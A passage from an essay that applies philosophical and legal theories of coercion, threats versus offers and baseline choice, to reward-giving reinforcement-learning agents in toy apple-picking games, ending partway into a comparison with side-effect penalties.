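| Conditional gift, recipient keeps the patch | 4 | 3 |

Under the new schedule, the recipient does better by ceding the patch. The agents then get 10 together, up from 7. But the recipient, which had been getting 6, can now get at most 5.

### Nozick's conditions

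Nozick's 1969 essay gives a list of conditions for coercion. In the slightly simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with this example's agents filled in, the giver coerces the recipient if and only if:

- the giver aims to stop the recipient from choosing to keep the patch;
- the giver communicates a claim to the recipient;
- according to the claim, if the recipient keeps the patch, the giver will bring about a consequence that makes keeping it less desirable than ceding it;
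- the recipient finds the claim credible;
- the recipient cedes the patch;
- part of its reason for doing so is to make that consequence less likely.

An ordinary sale can come close to meeting all of these conditions. A bookseller tells a customer that she can't have a first edition unless she pays a high price. She believes him, and she pays partly because she doesn't want to leave without the book. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* objects that Nozick's conditions on the coercer fit a bookseller who raises his prices about as well as they fit an armed robber.

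Nozick classed the robber's proposal as a threat and the bookseller's as an offer by comparing each with his baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

The encyclopedia's rule identifies the refusal outcome by whichever of a proposal's two consequences the recipient likes less, because the wish to avoid that consequence makes the proposal work. Here the consequences are a gift of 2 and no gift, so the relevant outcome is the 4 that the recipient gets by keeping the patch, not the 5 for complying. If the 5 counted, a robber could turn his threat into an offer by giving his victim something valuable in exchange for her purse.

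The new schedule is a threat if the baseline is the 6 the recipient used to get, but an offer if the baseline is the 4 it would get in a world without gifts.

A test by Steiner (1975), which *Coercive Offers* describes and then rejects, also depends on the outcome of complying. Under it, a proposal is a threat if complying and refusing both leave the recipient worse off than no proposal would have. It is an offer if complying is better than refusing and refusing is as good as no proposal. If the value of no proposal falls between those of complying and refusing, the proposal is a mixture called a throffer.

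Steiner's test is useful when the recipient was unsure whether the gifts would continue. Suppose it believed they would continue with probability q. Without a proposal, it would then get 4 + 2q on average. If q is above one half, that is more than the 5 it gets by complying, and the new schedule is a threat. If q is lower but not zero, the schedule is a throffer, because the recipient gains by complying and loses by refusing. Under the definition used here, a throffer is still a threat, since its refusal outcome is below the baseline. *Coercive Offers* objects that an offer can be so unattractive that refusing it is better than accepting. That is true, but it doesn't affect this example, where complying is better than refusing.

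### The merchant who raises his prices

Harry Frankfurt thought Nozick had chosen the wrong baseline. A 2026 lecture handout on Frankfurt explains his objection with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant makes his customers worse off than they were and than they expected to be, but he hasn't threatened them, only made them a poorer offer. One could describe the giver in the example in the same way, since it used to give its gift for nothing and now requires a patch worth 1 in return.

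One of Nozick's own cases supports the opposite view. A drug dealer who regularly sells to an addict says he will now supply the drug only if the addict beats someone up. Nozick thought the dealer was both threatening to withhold the usual supply and offering drugs in exchange for the beating. A stranger who made the same proposal would only be making an offer. A companion handout on Nozick questions this, and compares the dealer to a shop that has sold bread at one price for a year and then charges much more.

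The dealer does seem to do something worse than the baker, but the cases differ in more than the customer's expectations. The addict needs the drug badly, may have nowhere else to get it, and has to commit an assault in return. The baker's customer can go to another shop if they dislike the new price.

Frankfurt's alternative is to compare the recipient's situation with what would have happened without the proposer's intervention. The proposal is a threat if the intervention leaves the recipient worse off. Without the merchant there would be no goods to buy, so his customers lose nothing by refusing the higher price. Without the giver's gifts the recipient would get 4, the same as it gets for refusing, so the new schedule is an offer.

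This result depends on what one subtracts. Subtracting only the new condition would leave the old gift in place and return the baseline to 6. Frankfurt can't mean that, because subtracting only the merchant's price rise would leave the customers paying the old price, and the merchant would be threatening them after all. One could also subtract the giver, along with everything it does in the task. If the giver had been picking apples that the recipient would otherwise have picked, the recipient might get 7 without it, and would then have been worse off with the giver than alone, even when the gift was unconditional. Subtracting only the gifts seems closest to what Frankfurt says about the merchant.

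He allowed an exception that covers the drug dealer. Refusing to provide a benefit is a threat if the proposer has the recipient in his power, which requires that

- the recipient can't readily get the benefit from anyone else,
- it needs the benefit to avoid a significant decline in its welfare, and
- the proposer demands an unfair or improper price.

The recipient in the example meets the first condition, because there is only one giver. The second is doubtful, because losing the gift takes the recipient from 6 to 4 and nothing in the task makes 4 a dangerous level. The condition would be easier to meet if an agent dropped out of the game whenever it got less than 5. The terms don't look exploitative, since the recipient gives up 1 to get 2. They might if the patch it gave up were worth 1.9, although a learner would cede that too.

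So Frankfurt would probably call the new schedule an offer. He also thought that people could give in to a threat without being coerced. Someone who hands a mugger her wallet because it is sensible has given in to a threat, but in his view she was coerced only if the threat worked on a motive that she couldn't control and didn't want to be moved by. A standard reinforcement learner has no preferences about its own motives, so by this test even an obvious threat would not coerce it.

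### Today's reward and tomorrow's threat

People who rely on a benefit often experience its withdrawal as a punishment. The political scientist David Baldwin built his account of rewards and punishments on this fact in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). In his account, a reward improves the recipient's position compared with what it expected, and a punishment worsens it, so a $100 bonus is not a reward for someone who expected $200.

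Whether withholding a reward is a punishment depends on whether the recipient expected it. Baldwin's example is an employer who says, "No bonus for you tomorrow unless you work hard today". This is a threat the day before the firm traditionally hands out Christmas bonuses, but not the day after, because nobody then expects another bonus.

Rewards also change what people expect. Baldwin wrote that "today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat", and that the threat may prepare the way for another promise. If the giver had proposed its trade before paying anything, the recipient would have expected 4, and the offer of 2 for the patch would have been a promise of a reward. The same offer made after years of free gifts is a threat. *Rewarding North Korea* studies the 1994 agreement in which the United States used incentives to influence North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons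 program, and finds that diplomatic and political pressures on both sides altered the baseline of expectations.

Because expectations change, Baldwin insisted on setting the baseline at the moment the attempt to influence begins. He criticized his colleague Robert Dahl for failing to do this. Dahl had argued that a very large reward works like a penalty, since a person who has adjusted to the prospect stands to lose by not complying. That reasoning would imply that anyone with a job is under threat. Baldwin pointed out that people adjust only after the reward has been promised.

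Fixing the date solves that problem but makes the verdict depend on where one attempt ends and another begins. Suppose the new schedule has been running for 10,000 rounds. If the giver is still carrying out the change it made at the start, the baseline is 6 and every round contains a threat. If each round is a new attempt, the baseline is 4, because the recipient now expects to get 4 for keeping the patch. It does get 4, so the threat has become an offer even though the giver has kept to the same schedule.

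Baldwin had practical reasons for distinguishing threats from promises. He hypothesized that threats tend to produce fear and resistance, that promises tend to produce hope, and that people who have been rewarded are more willing to cooperate later. A standard reinforcement learner has only a weak analogue of these different reactions, in prediction errors that disappear as its critic adjusts. Baldwin was explaining how influence works, so he could set the baseline by the recipient's perceptions. That choice is harder to justify when judging whether the giver did something wrong.

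### Old money and new money in American law

American courts face similar questions about government benefits. The government may not punish people for exercising a constitutional right, but it often has no duty to give them a grant or subsidy, so courts must decide whether it may withhold the money from those who exercise the right. Simons (1989), in *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions*, argued that courts should judge a pure threat to make the citizen worse off as strictly as a direct penalty, and a pure offer less strictly. Distinguishing the two again requires a baseline, and Kreimer (1984), in *Allocational Sanctions*, proposed three.

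| Baseline | What it asks about the example | Refusal outcome of 4 is |
|---|---|---|
| History | What did the recipient get before? | A threat, since it got 6 |
| Equality | What do similar recipients get for keeping their patches? | A threat if the giver still pays them 2, an offer if it pays them nothing |
| Prediction | What would the giver pay if it could not attach the condition? | A threat if it would have gone on paying, an offer if it would have stopped |

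Under the prediction baseline, the giver's own rewards matter. It received 1 per round while giving unconditionally, and it gets 3 by stopping. If it cares only about its own reward, it had a good reason to stop whether or not it could get the patch, so it has ended a gift and made a separate offer to buy the patch. A LIO giver in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments had no such reason, because giving did not reduce its own reward. If such a giver would otherwise have kept giving, it withholds only to put pressure on the recipient.

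Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a general test for coercion in several areas of law. A threat is contrived if the proposer would not have done the threatened thing had it been unable to make threats. Otherwise it is only a warning. Nozick drew a similar line for an employer who says he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. The employer is threatening them if he would rather stay open but has committed himself to closing in order to influence the vote, and warning them if he would close after such a vote even if he had not told them beforehand.

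The best-known ruling on a withheld benefit is *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The federal government and the states jointly pay for Medicaid, a health insurance program for people on low incomes. The Affordable Care Act extended it to more adults, and a state that refused the extension stood to lose its existing Medicaid funding as well as the new money. The Supreme Court struck down the threat to the existing funds because, in a phrase that Elhauge quotes, it "crossed the line distinguishing encouragement from coercion". The government could still offer the new money only to states that accepted the extension.

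In the example, this rule would require the giver to keep giving the old 2 and offer a new gift in exchange for the patch. If the new gift were also 2, the recipient would get 7 for ceding the patch and 6 for keeping it. The giver would get 3 if the recipient accepted, which is more than the 1 it gets from unconditional giving but less than the 5 it gets by making the old gift conditional on ceding the patch.

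History can't fully explain the ruling, though. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court had allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Those states were also losing money they had been getting. The cases differed largely in the amount at stake. The withheld highway money was less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget, while federal Medicaid funding made up more than 10% of the average state's. So a proposal can be a threat by the history baseline and still be too small to coerce, which suggests that a loss of 2 out of 6 matters more than a loss of 2 out of 600.

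Elhauge argues, plausibly, that the contrived-threat test explains the Medicaid ruling, since the government presumably had no wish to end Medicaid in any state and would have kept paying if the cut-off had been useless as a threat. Mitchell Berman's *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA* (2012) analyzes the case using a theory without baselines, under which a conditional offer can be coercive even if the state has no duty to provide the benefit. Courts have not settled the matter. According to Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026), the Trump administration's unilateral approach to federal spending has forced judges to confront questions about spending conditions that had been mostly dormant, and in early decisions judges have missed the difference between conditions based in legislation and conditions the executive imposes by itself.

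Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who disagreed with the Court on this point, raised an objection that applies to any baseline set by history. She argued that Congress could have achieved the same result without threatening existing funds by repealing Medicaid and then passing a new, larger program that states could accept or decline.

A giver can do this much more easily than Congress can. It could stop giving for 50 rounds and then return with its conditional schedule. In a one-round task, a recipient whose critic corrects a tenth of its error each time would by then expect a gift of about 0.01, so the schedule would count as an offer. The giver would also gain from the delay, since it gets 3 per round while it gives nothing. Baldwin could answer that if the giver stopped in order to lower the recipient's expectations, the attempt to influence the recipient began then, and the baseline is still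 6. That answer seems right, but it relies on knowing why the giver stopped, which can't be determined from the recipient's expectations.

### Where expectations mislead

Expected payoffs are a better baseline than past payoffs when the giver has announced that a gift is temporary. Suppose the giver says at the start that it will pay for 100 rounds, then asks for the patch in round 101. The recipient has been getting 6, but if it understood the announcement, it now expects 4 and has no more cause for complaint than a customer whose free trial has ended.

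Many learning agents could not have understood the announcement. A LIO recipient gets no messages, and if it can't observe the round number, it can't learn when the gifts will end. Its critic would still predict a gift in round 101. It would be odd if the giver had made a threat only because the recipient couldn't tell which round it was in. One could instead ask what a well-informed recipient would have expected, but then the baseline depends on how likely the giver was to keep paying rather than on this recipient's expectations. That is close to Kreimer's prediction baseline. A giver could also exploit the rule by calling all of its gifts temporary and then paying them indefinitely.

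Frankfurt's account has more trouble with a gift that the giver began in order to create dependence. Baldwin describes someone who rocks a boat so that his offer to stop, if the other person will row, looks like a reward. A giver can set up its proposal with kindness instead. If it gave the free 2 only so that it could later threaten to take it away, most people would think worse of the giver, but the result of the subtraction test is still 4, so the proposal still counts as an offer.

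Preparing a standard learner with free gifts would be a waste, because it would have ceded the patch for 2 on the first day, and the giver lost 2 with every free gift. An unconditional gift also doesn't lead such a learner to neglect its other sources of reward, as it might lead a person to, because the gift adds the same amount whatever the learner does. To make the recipient dependent, the giver has to use rewards to bring about a change that lasts after the rewards stop.

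Suppose half of the recipient's 4 comes from trees that it has to tend, and the giver pays it 3 per round to leave them alone. The recipient gets 5 per round until the trees die. The giver then stops these payments and offers 2 for the patch, so the recipient gets 3 if it accepts and 2 if it refuses. Subtracting only the latest gift gives a baseline of 2, which makes the proposal an offer. If every gift since the beginning is subtracted, the trees are still alive and the baseline is 4, so the proposal is a threat that leaves the recipient worse off even if it complies. The second answer is better, so the baseline has to exclude all gifts starting with the first one that changed the recipient's alternatives. The expectation baseline gets this case right without that adjustment, because the recipient had been expecting 5.

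A baseline set by the recipient's expectations works badly when the recipient expects to be mistreated. Suppose there are no gifts, and the giver hits the recipient with a beam every round, which lowers the recipient's reward from 4 to 2. The giver then proposes to stop if the recipient cedes the patch. The recipient would get 3 for complying and 2 for refusing. Since it expected 2, the proposal counts as an offer. Baldwin accepts this consequence and describes a conditional commitment to stop punishing someone as a promise. That may correctly describe how the proposal feels to the recipient, but the giver is using violence to get the patch. If the baseline is instead what the recipient would get without the giver's actions, it is 4, and the proposal counts as a threat.

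The same weakness appears when the giver only gives gifts. Attaching a condition to a gift is a threat if the giver has given reliably for years, but any condition is only an offer if the giver has started and stopped so often that the recipient expects nothing. The less the recipient expects, the fewer of the giver's conditions count as threats, and the giver can lower those expectations itself. Nozick noticed this problem in the case of a slave who expects a beating every day, and it led him to consider what the recipient ought to get as well as what it expects.

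## Does it depend on what the recipient is owed?

Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. The owner then says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer when judged against what usually happens, because a slave who refuses gets only the beating he would have had anyway. But it is a threat when judged against what morality requires, since nobody should be beating him or owning him at all.

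Nozick thought the slave faced a threat. When the predicted course of events differs from the morally required one, he proposed using whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the baseline is the morally required course. For the addict whose dealer suddenly demands that he assault someone, the morally required course is that the dealer sells him nothing. The addict prefers his usual supply, so the baseline is the predicted course.

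Because an agent that cares only about reward prefers whichever course gives it more, its baseline under Nozick's rule is the larger of what it expects and what it is owed. A giver can no longer turn a threat into an offer by teaching the recipient to expect less than it is owed. In the apple-picking example, suppose the giver owes the recipient nothing. The recipient is then due only the 4 it gathers for itself, but it expects 6 because of the usual gift. Its baseline is 6, so making that gift conditional is a threat. The rule treats a generous giver more harshly than one that has never given anything, which could propose the same trade as an offer.

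### Letting the recipient's wishes decide

In *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, Gorr (1986) wanted an account of coercion with no moral terms. He asked why the recipient's preferences should matter less when the two baselines agree than when they disagree, and he let those preferences decide every case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would like to get paid for nothing and customers would like free electricity. If those wishes set the baseline, much of ordinary commerce would count as coercion, including an employer's threat to fire shirkers and a power company's threat to cut off people who don't pay.

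A reward learner's preferences are even less restrained. LIO agents in the Escape Room can give a reward of at most 2, so the agent at the lever would do best if the giver gave it 2 whatever it did. Against that baseline, any schedule that gives less than 2 for refusing to pull the lever is a threat, even if it is the first offer of a reward for pulling it.

Gorr tried to avoid such results by counting only preferences about what the other party actively does. A shopkeeper who doesn't give his goods away is only omitting to act, so the customer's wish for free goods doesn't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* doubts that this restriction catches every ordinary transaction. Gorr also accepted the odd consequence that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to stop for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. Withholding a gift looks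 like an omission, so Gorr would probably not count it as a threat, even after years of giving.

### Wertheimer's two tests

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer made coercion depend on what the recipient is owed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a proposal coerces only if it meets two conditions. It must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right. It must also leave them no reasonable choice but to give in.

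The second test also involves a moral judgment, because it depends on what the proposer demands. Maximilian Kiener gives two examples in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on coercion. If someone will trample your flowers unless you kill a person, that doesn't entitle you to kill, but if someone will cut off your arm unless you damage a car, you may well be entitled to damage it.

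*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout, lays out Wertheimer's three ways to set the baseline for the first test. The statistical test uses what would normally happen without the proposer, the moral test uses what the recipient has a right to, and the phenomenological test uses how the proposal seems to the recipient. Suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning man only for $10,000. This is an offer by the statistical test, since the man would otherwise drown, but a threat by the moral test if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him.

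The table applies the tests to the recipient that gets 4 by keeping its patch.

| Test | Baseline | Making the gift conditional is |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 6 if the gift would have continued, 4 if it was about to end | A threat or an offer, accordingly |
| Moral | 4 if the giver owes nothing, 6 if it owes the gift | An offer or a threat, accordingly |
| Phenomenological | At first about 6, if a critic's estimate can stand in for how things seem | A threat at first |

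Wertheimer thought the right baseline depends on why someone is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his account needs the moral baseline to settle whether coercion was wrong and whether it reduces the victim's responsibility. By that baseline, a long run of free gifts makes withholding the next one a threat only if the recipient has gained a right to it. A person who has given up other income because of a regular gift might claim such a right, but the recipient in the example has given up nothing.

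The condition probably fails the second test as well. The recipient gets 5 by ceding the patch and 4 by keeping it, and 4 is what it got before the gifts began. Refusing therefore looks like a reasonable alternative, so the giver would not be coercing the recipient even if it owed the gift.

A standard learner would eventually cede the patch for a gain of 0.01, so one can't apply the second test by watching whether the recipient gives in. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, required the victim to be considerably better off complying than refusing, but he doubted that anyone could say exactly how much better. His example of an unclear case was a man who will throw ink on your $200 blazer unless you give him $199. The problem is worse for learners because reward has no natural unit. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the gap between ceding and keeping grows from 1 to 10,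 yet the same policy remains best. A usable threshold would have to be relative, perhaps to the recipient's total reward.

### The island employer and the blocked patch

Zimmerman wanted to explain the slave case without first deciding who has which rights. He conceded that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, since the slave prefers doing the task to a beating. But the slave would much rather not be a slave, and the owner actively keeps him from that. For Zimmerman, an offer is coercive if the recipient strongly prefers another feasible starting point that the proposer prevents.

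Zimmerman illustrated this with two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a bad job that will save him from starving. The second had no part in the kidnapping but sees the man's situation and makes a similar offer. He thought both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him. He made the same distinction between a seller who corners the market in penicillin and one who happens to own the only stock that survives a disaster.

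In a matching case, the recipient can work in only one place each round. Suppose it can gather 7 on a distant patch or 4 at home, and the giver blocks the way to the distant patch. The giver then offers 2 per round for help with its own trees, which the recipient can provide only if it works at home. Before counting the payment, the recipient loses 1 by helping and the giver gains 4.

| | Recipient | Giver |
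|---|---|---|
| Distant patch open, no deal | 7 | 3 |
| Patch blocked, recipient refuses | 4 | 3 |
| Patch blocked, recipient helps for 2 | 5 | 5 |

If the baseline removes only the gifts, the recipient's baseline payoff is 4 and the proposal is an offer. If it also removes the giver's blocking, the baseline payoff is 7, which is more than the recipient gets even by accepting. On Zimmerman's account, the giver is coercing the recipient because the giver blocked the way. If a fallen tree had blocked it instead, the same proposal would at most be exploitation.

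The blocking also makes the deal possible. If the distant patch were open, the giver would have to give the recipient more than 4 to keep it at home, and the help is worth only 4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that in cases like this the coercion lies in the blocking, not the offer. The payoffs support this reply. Removing the offer lowers the recipient's payoff from 5 to 4, so a ban on the payment would hurt it, while removing the blocking raises its payoff to 7. The encyclopedia suggests that the disagreement may be more about words than substance.

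The reply seems right about the remedy, but it understates the offer's part in the harm. If the giver can't reward help, it gets 3 whether or not it blocks the patch. It gains from blocking only because it can then get help for a small gift. A gift-only channel can therefore give an agent a reason to harm another in the task, even though no one receives a gift for doing the harm.

Zimmerman thought intention might matter too. He compared two prosecutors who each charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer him a lesser charge in return for evidence. One believes he can prove trafficking and thinks of the bargain afterwards. The other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the man into a bargain. Zimmerman judged only the second offer coercive. A giver that occupied the distant patch for its apples would resemble the first prosecutor, and one that blocked the patch to get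 labor for a smaller reward would resemble the second.

Ownership complicates his account further, because it is hard to leave rights out of judgments about coercion. A journal editor asked Zimmerman to consider two cases. In the first, a thief steals a car its owner needs, then offers to return it if the owner does a disagreeable task. In the second, the person making the offer is the car's rightful owner, who has just recovered it from someone who stole it years before. Zimmerman found the first offer plainly coercive and was unsure about the second. He added that we might have to give up some intuitions to keep the theory. But if the giver owned the distant patch, blocking it would be much like locking one's own gate, and many people would no longer call the giver's offer coercive.

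### Trouble with moral baselines

Deciding first what the recipient is owed is a problem because people often call a bargain coercive to explain what is wrong with it. Zimmerman argued that if they must already know that the bargain violates someone's rights, the real dispute is settled before they can call it coercion. Kiener reports related objections that moralized accounts are circular, make the concept of coercion redundant and reverse the order of explanation. In the apple example, an observer would have to conclude that the giver ought to keep giving rewards before calling its condition a threat.

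Zimmerman also discussed a case from Daniel Lyons in which a donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor doesn't owe the college money, and the demand may be just, but Zimmerman still called this a coercive threat. He used the case against Frankfurt's requirement that the proposer take improper advantage. The case is just as much a problem for Wertheimer, because the college has no right to the donations. Anyone who shares Zimmerman's intuition has to accept that withholding a gift can be coercive even when nobody owes it. But the intuition seems to depend on the college having come to count on the money, which brings back the problems of a baseline set by expectations.

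Moral baselines also make it hard to describe justified coercion. A police officer who tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot seems to be legitimately coercing him. But if only illegitimate threats coerce, the officer isn't coercing anyone. Similarly, a learning agent might withhold gifts from a neighbor until the neighbor stops stripping the trees bare. If the neighbor has no right to the gifts, this counts as an offer under the moral baseline, although the neighbor may get the same rewards as a victim of extortion.

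Defenders can point to cases where the moral distinction is the one that matters. In an example from Kiener, one employer threatens to fire a worker unless she does her job, and another threatens to fire her unless she sleeps with him. Both would withhold the same wage, but only the second threat seems coercive. An account based only on the size of the withheld payment can't distinguish the two threats.

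The legal theorist Robert Hale challenged the idea of a neutral set of rights in 1923. Property is a right to exclude others, and the state backs it with force. Exclusion limits what everyone else can do, so on Hale's view coercion pervades markets. Similarly, the recipient in the apple-picking example gathers 4 at home partly because of the designer's rules about who may pick where. Different rules would change the baseline and might turn the same proposal from an offer into a threat.

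Matt Zwolinski replies in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) that Hale's argument counts too much as coercion. The state also backs people's rights to exclude others from their own bodies, so a person who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. If coercion is everywhere, Zwolinski argues, the concept can't identify which arrangements deserve criticism. He also rejects the libertarian answer that voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive, because the concept of coercion would then add nothing to the concept of rights.

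He instead accepts that markets coerce in a descriptive sense and asks how much that coercion matters in each case. It matters less where people have alternatives, their vital interests are safe and power is dispersed. By these criteria, coercion matters more in a company town than in a competitive market with a decent safety net.

The kidney case is a good answer to the claim that all enforced exclusion is equally objectionable. It is a weaker answer to the more modest claim that somebody chose the baseline, which is literally true in a simulated orchard. Zwolinski's grading is useful there because a designer can check most of its criteria. In the apple example, the condition is more worrying because the recipient has only one possible giver, but less worrying because the recipient can live on 4.

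### Coercion without a baseline

Some philosophers have tried to identify coercion without comparing what happens after a refusal to any baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such accounts, which differ on whether withholding a gift is coercive.

Joel Feinberg's account comes closest to the way a learner works. He measured coercion by the pressure the victim feels, which depends on how unwelcome the threatened consequence is to that person. The coercer must also control the victim's options, so that the victim can't refuse and still avoid the consequence. The giver meets this condition, since the recipient can't keep both its patch and the gift. If a learner's pressure is the difference in reward between complying and refusing, a withheld gift and an equal penalty coerce to the same degree. A difference of 1 per round may be too small to coerce either way. The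 drawback is that a sufficiently tempting offer would also coerce, and so would threatening a pat on the back to someone terrified of one.

Mitchell Berman's test is whether carrying out the threat would be wrong. People are usually allowed to stop giving gifts, so they are usually allowed to threaten to stop. But whether an act is wrong can depend on the reason for it. A giver that would rather keep its 2 has an ordinary reason to stop, while one that stops only to punish the recipient may be doing something wrong. Blackmail is a difficulty for the test, because a blackmailer might threaten to reveal something he has a right to reveal.

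Grant Lamond distinguishes coercive threats by the coercer's intention. In his view, the coercer proposes to do something because the other person doesn't want it. LIO givers in the Prisoner's Dilemma come close to this when giving carries no penalty, because their only reason to withhold a gift is then to move the recipient toward cooperation. A giver that is penalized for giving has another reason to withhold. One objection, from the encyclopedia, is that some deliberate disadvantages need no special justification, such as seating a social rival between two bores at dinner. It is also hard to say what counts as a disadvantage without a baseline for comparison.

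Joan McGregor sees coercion as a use of superior bargaining power. The weaker party must depend on the stronger, for example because there is nobody else to deal with. The stronger party must also be able to influence whether the weaker one suffers a serious evil, such as loss of life, health or security. The apple example only partly meets these conditions, as it does Frankfurt's similar ones, because there is only one giver but losing the gift does no serious damage.

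Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that the baseline problem arises because philosophers since Nozick have studied what the victim stands to gain or lose from a proposal and neglected what gives the coercer its power. He thinks coercers use a power to constrain or disable people, typically through force or the threat of it. Offers generally don't use that power. The giver can't stop the recipient from keeping its patch, so on Anderson's account withholding a gift is probably not coercion. Using the Harvest beam to remove a rival from play would be coercion, and blocking the distant patch probably would be too.

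Of these accounts, Anderson's is the most favorable to gift-only channels, if agents can't disable each other in the task. One objection is that a giver that supplies nearly all of an agent's reward can control it as reliably as a locked door would. Anderson could reply that the agent can still refuse, but this reply is weaker for a trained learner, which may refuse only when it happens to make a random move.

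Power can also matter apart from any particular threat. Lovett (2024) argues in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* that coercion is objectionable because it creates asymmetries of power, and applies the idea to withholding aid. If only one of two agents can give rewards, their power is unequal even before that agent attaches a condition. Letting both give rewards would reduce this asymmetry.

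Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, distinguishes two concepts of coercion, one as a type of wrong and the other as a type of bad. This distinction may explain some of the disagreement about withheld gifts. Berman's test is whether the giver has done something wrong. But an agent whose behavior depends almost entirely on rewards from another agent may be in a bad position even if nobody has wronged it.

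### What could anyone owe a learning agent?

These philosophers were writing about people, and their accounts of rights don't automatically extend to software. Zimmerman thought that animals could be coerced if they can work out the best means to their ends, which suggests that his account could cover learning agents too. But his account leaves open what anyone owes those agents. The following suggestions extend the philosophers' ideas to cases they don't discuss.

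Agents that share a resource might have a claim to part of it. John Locke held that people may keep what they have worked for as long as they leave enough, and as good, for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition can be a baseline for judging coercive arrangements. In Harvest, an agent that picks an area bare leaves others neither enough nor as good. If the distant patch belongs to nobody, Locke's condition could forbid the giver from closing it off, and 7 would become the moral baseline. A right to the old gift of 2 would be harder to derive, because without gifts the recipient already gathers 4 of the 7 apples, which is more than an equal share.

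Agreements could create more definite claims. Gorr considers a customer who pays $5,000 for a service. The provider then demands another $5,000 before delivering it. Gorr counts this as coercion, even though the provider only threatens not to do something. By making the agreement, the provider began a course of events that will leave the customer with neither the money nor the service.

The same thing can happen through a gift-only channel. Suppose the recipient permanently cedes its first patch in return for a promised 2 every round, which brings its payoff to 5. The giver then withholds the payment unless the recipient also cedes a second patch worth 1. Refusing leaves the recipient with 3, and complying leaves it with 4. Both are less than the 5 it would get if the giver kept its promise, so the demand is a threat by the moral baseline, even though no payment is negative.

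The threat works because the recipient has already kept its side of the bargain. If it could take back the first patch, it would get 4 by refusing and would gain nothing by complying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes thought that whoever performs first under a contract has no assurance that the other side will follow unless some power can compel it. A gift-only channel has no such power, so a designer who lets agents make promises would need the environment to enforce them. A LIO recipient gets no messages, so ending its gifts breaks no promise, however long they have lasted.

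Other claims might belong to the people the agents act for. Suppose the recipient in the original example gathers apples for an owner, and the gifts are only numbers in its training signal. The owner gets 4 apples if the recipient keeps its patch, but only 3 if it cedes the patch to get the gift. Withholding the gift doesn't harm the owner, so the owner would have more reason to complain that the recipient was bribed than that it was threatened.

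If the gifts are money that reaches the owner, the owner, like the agent, gets 5 when the agent complies and 4 when it refuses. The owner might then have a complaint about the withheld payment, for instance if the giver's owner had signed a contract to make it. The agents' rewards and policies could be identical in both cases, so we can't determine a moral baseline from the rewards alone.

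## How can a no-incentive baseline be fixed for reinforcement learners?

A no-incentive baseline is what the recipient would have got if the giver had not tried to influence it through gifts, regardless of what anyone owes the recipient. For people, we can usually only guess at this. With software agents, a researcher can switch the gifts off and run the agents again, but there are several ways to do this, and they produce different baselines.

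Combining two earlier cases shows how much the answers differ. The recipient could gather 7 on a distant patch, but the giver blocks the way, so the recipient gathers 4 at home and the giver gathers 3. For a long time, the giver also hands over 2 every round without asking for anything, which leaves the recipient with 6 and the giver with 1. Then the giver starts handing over the 2 only if the recipient helps with the giver's trees. Helping reduces the recipient's reward by 1 and is worth 4 to the giver. The recipient now gets 5 if it helps and 4 if it refuses.

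### Six candidates

Let r and g be the recipient's and giver's policies just before the giver imposed its condition, and let E(r, g) be the recipient's average environment reward per round under those policies.

| Baseline | Procedure | Formula | Value | The refusal outcome of 4 makes the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policies | Replay the trained agents from the start with all gifts at zero | E(r, g) | 4 | An offer |
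| Gifts off from now on | Keep the present situation and set later gifts to zero | E(r, g), starting from the present | 4 | An offer |
| Retraining | Train new agents without a channel | Average of E(r′, g′) over training runs | 7 | A threat |
| Same-size unconditional gift | Pay the average gift whatever the recipient does | E(r, g) + average gift | 6 | A threat |
| Past average or critic | Average the recipient's past total rewards, or read its critic before the change | Mean past reward, or (1 − γ) × critic's estimate | 6 | A threat |
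| Equal split | Divide what both agents earn without gifts | (4 + 3) / 2 | 3.5 | An offer |

r′ and g′ are the policies that new agents learn without the channel. The average gift is 2 if the recipient always helps. Multiplying the critic's estimate by 1 − γ converts it to a reward per round. For example, when the discount factor γ is 0.99, a steady reward of 6 per round has a discounted total of 600.

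### Switching the gifts off

Freezing the policies takes the least computation, but the result depends on when the researcher copies them. A recipient copied before the change keeps its 4, while one copied after it has learned to help would get only 3, because a frozen policy can't learn that the gifts have stopped and would keep helping. If the policy also takes recent gifts as an input, its training may not have covered a long run of zeros, and its behaviour then may be arbitrary.

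Freezing the policies also preserves any harmful behavior that agents learned from the gifts. An agent that a giver has rewarded for firing its beam at a rival in an apple patch will keep firing when the gifts are set to zero. The rival's baseline is then as bad as its refusal outcome. Similarly, a recipient rewarded for neglecting its fruit trees would still neglect them in the replay.

Switching the gifts off from now on has a different weakness, because the baseline then includes any damage already done, such as the death of the neglected trees.

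Researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop agents from causing needless damage while doing a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalized an agent according to how far the state of its environment departed from a comparison state. They considered three comparison states:

- the state in which the agent started;
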